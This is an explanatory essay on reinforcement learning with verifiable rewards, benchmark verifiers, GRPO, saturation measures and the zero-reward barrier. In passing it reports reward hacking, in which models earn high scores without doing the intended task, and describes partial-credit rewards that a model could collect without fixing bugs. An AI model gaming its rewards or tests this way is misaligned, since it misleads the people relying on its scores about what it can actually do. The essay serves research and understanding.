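# Can reinforcement learning saturate any verifiable benchmark, and what do the scores then mean?

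## Benchmarks, verifiers and reinforcement learning

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, called items, with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A language model is a system, like the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text piece by piece. In many of the benchmarks that companies quote when they release a language model, a program called a verifier, rather than a person, decides whether an answer counts as correct. Verifiers range from simple answer keys to elaborate proof checkers.

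A program that can mark a test, called a verifier, can also mark practice problems. Since 2024, AI developers have put a great deal of computing power into training in which a model attempts problems, a verifier marks the attempts, and the model is adjusted to make the successful ones more likely. Many researchers have concluded that this training can raise the score on any machine-marked benchmark to the maximum. Whether they are right, and what a score near the maximum would show about the model, depends a good deal on how the marking and the training work.

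### What goes into a score

Write v(x, y) for the verifier's verdict on answer y to item x: 1 if it accepts the answer, 0 if it does not. A model's score on a benchmark of N items is the average verdict:

score = (1/N) × [v(x₁, y₁) + v(x₂, y₂) + … + v(x_N, y_N)]

In mathematics the verifier is usually an answer key. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, suits this well because every answer is a number. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the usual arrangement. The model must put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer without grading the working.

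For code, the verifier is a test suite. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. One problem is to write a function that adds 1 to every element of a list; the verifier runs the model's function on sample lists and checks the output. Earlier benchmarks compared a program's text with a reference solution, which works badly because many different programs can solve the same problem. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than correct ones did.

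Formal proof is the strictest case of verification. In miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, the model has to write its proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Isabelle accepts the proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, reports a small model that proved 21.7% of the test items this way. Proofs are much harder to check without a formal language. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training problems for R1 because their correctness was too hard to determine automatically. Whether a task is verifiable therefore depends partly on the form the answer must take, and a theorem whose proof can be checked automatically in a formal language may not be verifiable when the proof is written in ordinary language.

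A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a model that fails an item once may solve it on the next try. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of items for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Running exactly k attempts per item gives a noisy figure, so Chen and colleagues drew a larger number n (they used 200), counted the c correct ones, and computed for each item

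pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, drawn from the n without replacement, are all failures. If 50 of 200 attempts succeed, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.95. The gap can be large in practice too: the Codex model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per item and 70.2% with a hundred.

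Pass@100 counts a success that only the verifier can identify. A user without the test suite would have a hundred programs and no sure way to tell which worked. Other selection rules give different scores. DeepSeek's R1-Zero reached 77.9% on the 2024 AIME in single attempts and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from a batch.

### One step of training

The Allen Institute for AI gave the method its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in *Tulu 3* (2024). In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task and the developer adjusts it according to the reward for its attempt, without ever showing it a correct solution. In RLVR, a verifier gives the reward. A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at a task.

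The most widely used recipe is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Take one problem and let the model attempt it eight times. Suppose the verifier accepts two of the attempts, so that the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. Their mean is 0.25. Their standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. GRPO gives each rollout an "advantage", its distance from the mean in units of that spread:

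- correct rollout: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- wrong rollout: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The training program then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make each piece of text in the two correct rollouts somewhat more probable in its context, and each piece in the six wrong ones somewhat less probable. The advantages determine the strength of these adjustments. Two further terms in the formula keep the model from changing too much at once. One removes the incentive to change a rollout's probability beyond a set ratio, and the other penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model. The program then draws new problems and repeats the process.

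An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the expectation instead, which saves the computation needed to train that network.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the arithmetic reduces to something simple. If a fraction p of the group is correct, a correct rollout gets √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). For groups of eight:

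| Correct rollouts | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success on a hard problem thus has a strong effect on the model, and so does a rare failure on an easy one. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, since dividing by the spread gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. Some later variants drop the division. The figures here follow the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size when computing the spread. Dividing by one less than the group size would give +1.62 and −0.54.

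If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The chance of at least one success in a group is pass@k, with k equal to the group size. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will produce at least one correct rollout in 56% of groups of sixteen.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with groups of 16 rollouts per problem. Each step used 32 problems, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of more than five million rollouts. Training started from a base model, meaning the model before this reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions at this stage, only a template that asked for reasoning followed by an answer. The rewards were for correct answers and for following the format. Over the run, R1-Zero's average single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

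### Verified answers and learned preferences

RLVR differs from the older reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in where the reward comes from. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and that model's prediction serves as the reward. Both can use the same algorithm. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 with rewards from a learned model, and *Tulu 3* used PPO with verifiable rewards.

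A learned reward can score tasks that no program can check, such as writing a helpful reply, but prolonged training against it can lead to reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score without doing the intended task. DeepSeek trained the final R1 model with rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and with learned preference models for general requests. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them led to reward hacking.

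According to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the key advantage of RLVR is that it has no reward-model error, and the one remaining way to fail is a solution that passes verification without being correct. The size of that risk depends on the verifier. It should be very small for a proof checker that works on a correctly stated theorem, but a suite of seven or eight tests leaves nearly all possible inputs untried.

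RLVR became standard quickly. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced the o1 model in September 2024 and showed its AIME accuracy rising steadily as the company used more computing power for reinforcement learning, but did not describe the reward. It also noted that the best models now scored so high on two older mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, that these were no longer useful for comparing them, a state researchers call saturation. DeepSeek published its recipe in January 2025, and *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) reports that by the end of the year essentially every major developer had released a reasoning model of this type. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training. It remains a major stage in 2026. For instance, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty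 in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still uses GRPO and a verifier that returns 0 or 1.

### Test items and training tasks

A benchmark item and an RLVR training task each have a prompt, an environment and a verifier. The environment consists of the files, tools and rules surrounding the attempt, though for a mathematics question there may be none. The benchmark's owner averages the verifier's verdicts and publishes the result, whereas the trainer uses them to update the model.

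*Tulu 3* is the clearest example. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, has separate training and test problems. *Tulu 3* trained its model on the 7,473 training problems, each preceded by the same eight worked examples used in its evaluation, and rewarded the model when the last number in its output matched the answer key. On the test problems, the score of the version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose from 84.3% to 87.6%.

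More elaborate training tasks also resemble benchmarks. R1's training data included 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each problem had a description of the fault, the faulty code and a set of tests to pass. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which DeepSeek then reported R1's score, has the same form. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert points to a public hub with more than 2,500 environments, including AIME, that are used for both training and measurement, and says the field is moving towards writing the code once for both.

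Nothing in the item itself, then, prevents anyone from training on it. Only a decision keeps the two apart. DeepSeek made such a decision for mathematics: it took its training problems from competitions held before 2023 and removed any that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, while conceding that this filter cannot catch a paraphrase. (The presence of test items in training data, or contamination, is a large subject of its own.)

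The decision rests on an old idea in statistics. A developer who wants to know how a model will do on a kind of problem collects a sample and keeps part of it out of training. A model that has memorised the training answers gains nothing on this held-out set, so the held-out score estimates only how the model would do on further problems from the same source. The Tulu result is good evidence about grade-school word problems in the GSM8K style, but the same model's average over all the benchmarks in the comparison rose only from 64.4 to 64.8.

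The estimate also assumes that nobody uses the held-out scores to steer the training, so keeping the items out of the training data is not quite enough. Suppose a team has twenty versions of a model, each with an even chance of solving any given HumanEval item in one attempt. Every version has a true score of 50%, but chance alone will scatter their measured scores with a standard deviation of about 3.9 points, and the best of the twenty will on average score about 57%. If the team releases that version and quotes its score, the figure will be some seven points too high, although no test item entered the training data. Real versions also differ in ability, so choosing the highest scorer brings some real improvement, but its score will still tend to overstate its ability.

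The textbook remedy is to make such choices with a third portion of the data, called a development set, and leave the test set alone until the end. The Tulu team used a development set to choose among saved copies of its model. Frontier companies have strong reasons not to hold out public benchmarks in this way, since customers and rivals read the scores. According to Lambert, they work to raise their results on fifty or more tests at once and treat these as "more of a training target than a monitoring lens". He adds that no company discloses which public benchmarks it held out and which it tried to improve on, so outside readers usually cannot tell whether a published score comes from a held-out benchmark.

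## The argument that any verifiable benchmark can be saturated

The best-known statement of the view that training can saturate any automatically graded test is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025). It starts from the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. For other tasks, checking is as hard as finding an answer, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but testing whether it is healthy would take years. Checking can be made easier by preparing an answer key for a mathematics contest or a good set of test cases for a programming problem.

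In Wei's view, anyone who can verify solutions to a task can also build a training environment for it. From this Wei derives "verifier's law": the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and tasks that are "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI". Wei then breaks verifiability into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
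2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: a trainer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better.

A task with these properties lets a developer quickly make many small adjustments to a model, each based on good information. Wei considers this the main reason verifiability matters.

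Wei says that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties. Most lack the fifth because each answer is marked either right or wrong, but Wei points out that averaging these marks over many items gives a graded score. The average helps in comparing models, but it does not rank two wrong answers to the same question, and GRPO would need such a ranking to learn anything from a group of eight failures.

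As evidence, Wei notes that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which weakens this evidence somewhat. If nearly every well-known benchmark is easy to verify, there are very few hard-to-verify ones to compare them with, and the successes could be due as much to larger models and more data as to verifiability.

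The law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", which excludes questions with no answer and presumably items with a wrong answer key. But nobody has a list of which tasks are possible, so a believer in the law can always explain an unsaturated benchmark by saying that its tasks are impossible or that there hasn't been enough time. Wei does make a firmer prediction, that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved within the next few years. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons, the kind of puzzle that Google's AlphaEvolve system works on by repeatedly guessing and checking. Nobody objects that the training problem is also the test problem here, because people want the answer itself.

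### Karpathy's version

Andrej Karpathy (2025) came to a similar view in *Verifiability* by asking which kinds of work AI would automate first. He argues that ordinary software automates what a programmer can specify, while trained neural networks automate what someone can verify. The model has to be able to practise the task, which requires an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (the model can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). For tasks that don't meet these conditions, developers have to fall back on imitation, which Karpathy considers weaker, or hope that ability carries over from other tasks.

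Wei's list does not include resettability, a requirement that excludes some tasks that are easy to check. For example, a shop can count the orders an advertisement brought in, but it cannot rerun the same week with a different advertisement.

In December 2025 Karpathy, who had by then left OpenAI, applied the idea to benchmarks in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025). He writes that benchmarks are "almost by construction verifiable environments" and so are immediately open to RLVR, or to a weaker method in which developers generate synthetic training data. In his account, teams at AI companies "inevitably" build training environments close to the benchmarks, and their models become very good at similar tasks but stay uneven elsewhere. Karpathy reports a general loss of trust in benchmarks as a result, and asks what it would look like to beat every benchmark and still not have artificial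 general intelligence. Wei describes much the same mechanism with excitement. Neither essay contains measurements, and Karpathy does not accuse any particular company.

Shunyu Yao's *The Second Half*, from April 2025, made a still earlier and broader version of the argument. It claimed that reinforcement learning "finally generalizes" and that a single recipe now works for software engineering, olympiad mathematics, operating a computer and creative writing. Yao concluded that evaluation would matter more than training from then on. Creative writing has no answer key, so Yao's claim depends partly on abilities transferring between tasks, not only on verification.

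### The argument in five steps

None of these essays sets the argument out premise by premise. A reasonable reconstruction is:

1. A benchmark needs a verifier.
2. A verifier can supply the reward for reinforcement learning.
3. Reinforcement learning raises whatever the trainer rewards.
4. Developers have the motive and the computing power to train for the benchmark.
5. So the score reaches its ceiling.

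Premise 1 is true of verifiable benchmarks by definition, though it fails for some others, such as LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. But the conclusion also requires an accurate verifier. If the answer key is wrong on 4% of the items, a model that answers every question correctly will score 96%, and it could get the remaining points only by reproducing the key's mistakes. For example, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) cites a report by OpenAI that in SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark, many of the tasks models often fail have tests that reject working solutions.

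Premise 2 requires checking to be cheap and quick enough for training, which is stricter than requiring it to be cheap enough for a test. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used about 5.3 million rollouts. A thousand machines could check them all in an hour and a half if each check took one second, but would need more than seven months if each took an hour. However, the trainer can use a verifier for similar tasks instead of the benchmark's own, and such tasks are plentiful in mathematics and programming.

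The argument depends heavily on premise 3, which requires that the model sometimes succeed and that what it learns on the training tasks carry over to the benchmark's items. There is evidence that training can stall when the model never succeeds. Long tasks are also harder to train on. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that with the usual method, a model may take thousands of steps and learn nothing until it submits a solution. A value function, a learned estimate of how well an attempt is going, could give feedback earlier. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but thinks developers could get the same results more slowly without them. If he is right, a task's length mostly affects how much compute training needs, rather than whether it works.

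There is some evidence for premise 4, much of it second-hand. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in the following year. Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams producing such environments. He suspected that researchers "take inspiration from the evals", perhaps without meaning to, because they want a new model's results to look good at release.

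This supports a claim only about benchmarks that developers care about. In an April 2026 talk, transcribed in Karpathy's *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy said that developers had probably left many verifiable environments out of training because ability in them is not worth much money. The summary itself, which Karpathy had a language model write, gives a rough formula that multiplies verifiability by training attention, data coverage and economic value. The formula is too rough to calculate with, but it implies that scores on a verifiable benchmark of no commercial or scientific interest may stay low because no one has tried to raise them.

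Even if the four premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. A score can keep rising for as long as training lasts and still stay well below the maximum. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, and the model never produces an acceptable answer on 40 of them, however long it trains. Its score will approach 92% but never exceed it. The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that the model can learn to solve every item through training. Wei's phrase "possible to solve" covers part of this, but a problem may be possible for someone to solve even if this model would never solve it by trial and error.

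### Degrees of verifiability

Another objection is that "verifiable" covers several properties, since a task can have some of the five on Wei's list and lack others. Three cases seem worth separating.

Some checks are expensive. A panel of specialists could mark a long legal argument reliably, but probably not five million of them. Other checks are slow. In the diet example, people might agree on what counts as success and still have to wait years for the result. More money helps with the expense, but it helps with the delay only if a quicker measurement predicts the final one.

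In the third case the check is quick and easy but covers only part of the task. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) observes that tests written by a language model can verify larger software systems almost automatically, but only "to an extent". It also gives the example of web search, where a user can click a link that the model supplies to see whether the page is real. The click does not show whether the page supports what the model wrote. Partial checks complicate the argument because reinforcement learning will improve the part that the verifier covers, but whether the rest also improves is an open question in each case.

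Verifiability can also change as models improve. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving 12 models, released over three years, the same task of reproducing a piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a check would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable. Later models did well enough that their partial progress could be measured. One task is weak evidence, but it suggests that a list of "verifiable tasks" made in one year may be too short a few years later.

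These distinctions barely weaken the argument when it is applied to a benchmark like AIME, where checking is instant, almost free and nearly complete. They matter more for benchmarks of long professional work, and even more for the work itself. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to mark, so success on benchmarks will tend to overstate how much of a job models can learn through the same kind of training.

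### What counts as saturated

The last step of the argument involves a ceiling, which is also part of how Akhtar and colleagues define a saturated benchmark. The top-performing models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be approaching the highest level that the benchmark seems to allow in practice. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. People often use "saturated" more loosely, for any benchmark with high scores. The definition doesn't include human performance, since models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another.

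To measure this, they take the scores of the five best models on a benchmark of n items. With s₁ for the best score and s₅ for the fifth, written as fractions, they estimate the noise in the difference, divide the gap by it, and turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

noise = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / noise

saturation index = exp(−R²)

A small gap relative to the noise gives an index near 1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model had 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The noise comes to 0.034, R to 0.30 and the index to 0.92. They count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. Their worked examples cover most of the range:

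| Benchmark | Items | Gap from first to fifth (points) | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | very high |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | very high |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | high |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | moderate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | low |

The sample consists of 60 text-only benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and usable leaderboards, then added some from widely cited papers and some to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark. By the index, 29 of the 60 (48%) showed high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high.

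The figure of 29 is less trustworthy than the ranking of the benchmarks, because it depends more on how the formula accounts for benchmark size. The formula divides by √n where the usual standard error would divide by n, so it treats the 500 problems of MATH-500 as if there were about 22. This was meant to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. With the usual formula, the index for MATH-500 falls from 0.92 to about 0.14, which would put it in the "low" group. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across the sample, the ranking stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five groups.

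The index also measures only the first of the two conditions. It treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling, however low its score. LiveBench has the highest index in the table although the leading models score only about 79% on it, and the paper describes this as stagnation. Some of the 29 have probably stagnated in the same way, in which case fewer than 48% meet the full definition.

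In a joint analysis of all the recorded properties, a benchmark's age and the size of its test set had the most consistent effects on saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this difference is not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated, since a larger n reduces noise, which lowers the index for the same gap.

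Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no reliable difference. Benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and benchmarks with templated questions did not differ significantly from the rest. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. The number of citations did not matter after accounting for age. Keeping the test private did not seem to help, but the sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to tell much about whether private or regularly refreshed tests resist saturation. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated at comparable ages, and ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard were still unsaturated, but the groups differ so much in age that the advantage is uncertain.

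Akhtar and colleagues think that repeated optimisation against a fixed target explains the effect of age, roughly as one would expect from the five-step argument, but they say their data cannot establish the cause. Older benchmarks were made when models were weaker and may be easier, so general progress could produce the same pattern without anyone training for the test. The study did not record how developers had trained the models, and some of its benchmarks do not use a program to verify answers. Its results show that saturation is common, but not how much of it is due to reinforcement learning.

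Saturation requires several developers to reach similar scores, so one model's perfect score is not enough. Suppose one model gets 100% on a 500-item benchmark and the fifth-best gets 80%. The saturation index is then about 0.004, in the lowest group, because the benchmark still clearly separates the leading models. But the top model has no room left to improve, so a later model from the same company could not show any progress. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) gives separate scores for how well a benchmark distinguishes between models and how much headroom remains. The five-step argument, if it works, applies to one developer at a time, so it does not by itself show that a benchmark will saturate.

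Saturation matters to someone choosing between models because the scores no longer distinguish them. Lambert cites Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in the same week of February 2026 with very small differences on the headline benchmarks. The scores did not show people which model to use, and they found the differences by working with both. Developers also stop reporting scores on saturated benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 had no reported scores at release on MATH-500 or on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. It cautions that a company may leave out a score because of cost or marketing, so a missing score does not prove saturation.

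### Three claims behind the slogan

The claim that reinforcement learning can saturate any verifiable benchmark can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The narrowest claim is that a developer can raise the score to its maximum on the same problems used in training. To test it, a researcher would train on a fixed set of problems and measure the score on that set, paying most attention to problems that the base model had never solved. Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration by Schaeffer in which fine-tuning a model directly on a test set produced almost perfect accuracy. That result doesn't establish the claim for RLVR, because fine-tuning on a test set shows the model the answers and RLVR does not. A problem that the model always fails may therefore stay unsolved however often it appears in training.

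A more interesting claim is that the score will also reach the ceiling on new items of the same kind, which is what most people would want "the model has learned to do it" to mean. The best evidence would come from comparing the model's scores before and after reinforcement learning on problems written after training had finished, by the same sort of people and to the same standard. *Tulu 3* reports roughly this kind of evidence on held-out GSM8K problems, though the score stayed some way below the ceiling.

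A reported gain depends on the score before training as much as on the score after it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official and standardised results for the same models, and found that the papers had significantly understated them. In quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than its base model did when measured properly. Better prompts, recommended sampling settings, a longer limit on the answer and a more careful program for extracting answers could have produced the same gains without training. An apparent gain may therefore mean only that the model has learned to give its answer in the format the grading program expects.

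A further difficulty is deciding how much "of the same kind" covers. Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every available problem and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second will probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. The first student earned those results fairly and would also do well on next year's contest problems. But the results are weaker evidence of how well that student would manage a large piece of software, and a model could likewise saturate unseen contest problems without becoming much better at a programmer's work.

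The remaining claim is that a model can reach the ceiling without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Answers that the verifier accepts but a competent person rejects would be strong evidence for this. A sharp fall in the score after someone rewords the questions, or adds tests to a programming task, would be weaker evidence, since rewording can also make a question harder. Enough such cases on a benchmark would undermine Wei's belief that AI had solved the task, but they would not refute the slogan, since the score would still have reached its ceiling.

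## Where reinforcement learning stalls

The third premise of the five-step argument, that reinforcement learning raises whatever the trainer rewards, holds only if the model earns some reward to begin with. If every attempt in a GRPO group fails, the model learns nothing from that group, a problem known as the zero-reward barrier.

### The zero-reward barrier

A language model gives almost every possible answer some probability, however small, so its success rate on a solvable problem is rarely exactly zero. In practice the question is whether a success turns up within the number of rollouts that the trainer can afford. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and the trainer samples 16 rollouts per group. The chance that a group contains a success is

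1 − (1 − 0.0001)^16 ≈ 0.0016

The chance that a group contains a correct solution is 0.16%, or about one in 625. If the problem comes up twenty times during the run, the model has only a 3% chance of ever solving it. Groups ten times as large would raise the chance per group to 1.6% but take ten times the compute.

Even standard training sets contain many problems that a model fails on every attempt. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that a base model failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 training problems from MATH, about 15%. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in a larger collection, and it solved fewer than half of the problems. They note that many training programs discard such problems to save computing power, which leaves the model no chance to learn them.

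Giving a model feedback on its failed attempts may not get it past the barrier. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a puzzle that needs no outside knowledge. The model receives a list of connections between points that form a star with ten branches, each ten points long. It has to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The 1.5-billion-parameter model never succeeded at the start. They tried a plain variant of GRPO, two methods that reward individual steps, and one that encourages varied answers by aiming for at least one success per group. The model's success rate stayed at zero with all four methods.

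The step rewards failed because they depend on the final reward. One of the methods, VinePPO, scores a step by letting the model continue several times from just before it and from just after it, and comparing how often the continuations succeed. If no continuation succeeds, every step scores zero. For the other method, Prakash and Buvanesh scored the steps with stronger models that could solve the puzzle 65% or 85% of the time. About half the steps then received a non-zero score, but the model being trained still did not learn, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters.

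Plain reinforcement learning did solve the large stars when half the training problems were smaller stars, with five branches of five points each. Even easier puzzles did not help. When the training data included two-branch stars, the model learned to check two branches and then commit to an answer, which fails when there are ten. With paths of only two points, it learned to look up a single connection. A mixture of all the sizes also worked, so a trainer may not need to know in advance which difficulty is right. However, the evidence comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle, and the paper leaves open whether the result extends to mathematics or programming.

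### Partial credit and partial solutions

Programming offers another way to get learning started, because a program can pass some of its tests and fail others. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the solutions, so that no model could have seen any in training. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each, and ordinary GRPO made no progress.

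They then trained in two stages. For about the first 100 steps, the reward was the fraction of tests that a program passed. This soon stopped helping, while fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. They then switched to the usual all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%. Within the attempts allowed, the trained model also solved all 100 test puzzles, none of which were in the training set.

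The number of rollouts helps explain why the second stage could work. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts in total. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, this gives about one success every 13 steps, which is enough to learn from when the puzzles share a method. The same approach failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the partial score rose a little but no program passed all its tests.

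Separate tests helped here while step rewards failed on the star puzzle, probably because the tests add information that the final verdict lacks, whereas VinePPO only redistributes that verdict. A program that passes six of ten tests has probably got something right, even if no program has yet passed all ten.

In mathematics there is usually only one answer to check, so Qu and colleagues used partial solutions instead. They collected problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they gave the model the shortest opening of a human-written solution that let it succeed at least once, and asked it to continue. If no opening worked, they used a random one of less than a quarter of the solution. Half of the training prompts included this guidance. They trained the model only on its own continuations, so it never learned to imitate the human text.

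The first two result columns below show performance on the hard training problems without guidance. The last column shows performance on the 2025 AIME, which was not used in training.

| Training problems | Hard, pass@1 | Hard, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| Hard, with guidance | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
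| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with guidance | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% |

Guidance clearly helped, but plain reinforcement learning on the hard problems had already raised pass@1 from 0.6% to 13.6%. The starting model solved a few of the problems when tested again, so failing 128 times meant that success was rare, not impossible. Even the best version left more than half of the hard problems unsolved after 16 attempts, although it had trained on them. This is evidence, at least for a small model and a run of this length, against even the narrowest form of the slogan, that a developer can always reach the maximum on the training problems.

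The table also shows easy problems hindering learning on hard ones, whereas the small stars helped with the large ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which training keeps improving the answers that already earn reward and so slows progress on the rest. In a test with one hard problem and one easy one, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning considerably, while a closely related one sped it up slightly. The small stars require the same method as the large ones, so they probably count as closely related. Sun and colleagues similarly found that practice on one family of factory puzzles prepared the model for their target family, while practice on another of about the same difficulty did not, apparently because only the first also involved matching patterns.

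Training can also go wrong when the model does earn reward. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) prove in a simplified mathematical setting that training's effect on each step depends on the chance of final success if the model takes the step, divided by the chance if it does not. Suppose the correct first step leads to a right answer only 10% of the time, because the model makes mistakes later, while a shortcut leads to one 30% of the time. Training will then favour the shortcut, even though a model with better later steps would do best by starting correctly. So a weak base model can settle on a method that can only ever solve some of the items.

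### An attempt at software repair

These problems are worse on long tasks that are scored only once, at the end. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a failed attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, the collection of real bug reports from which SWE-bench Verified comes. The model typed commands into an isolated copy of each project and received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed. Within about 30 steps, its output had shrunk to roughly four tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces one at a time.

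Verma changed the training settings over five further versions to prevent the collapse. The last ran stably for 146 steps, but the model had not learned to fix more bugs. Its average reward was 0.196 near the start and 0.181 at the end, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. By then Verma had added partial credit for things like the number of commands and the size of the code change. This kept the groups from all scoring zero, but the model could earn the credit without getting closer to a fix. The credit that worked for Sun and colleagues came from passing tests, which is much closer to the goal of fixing bugs.

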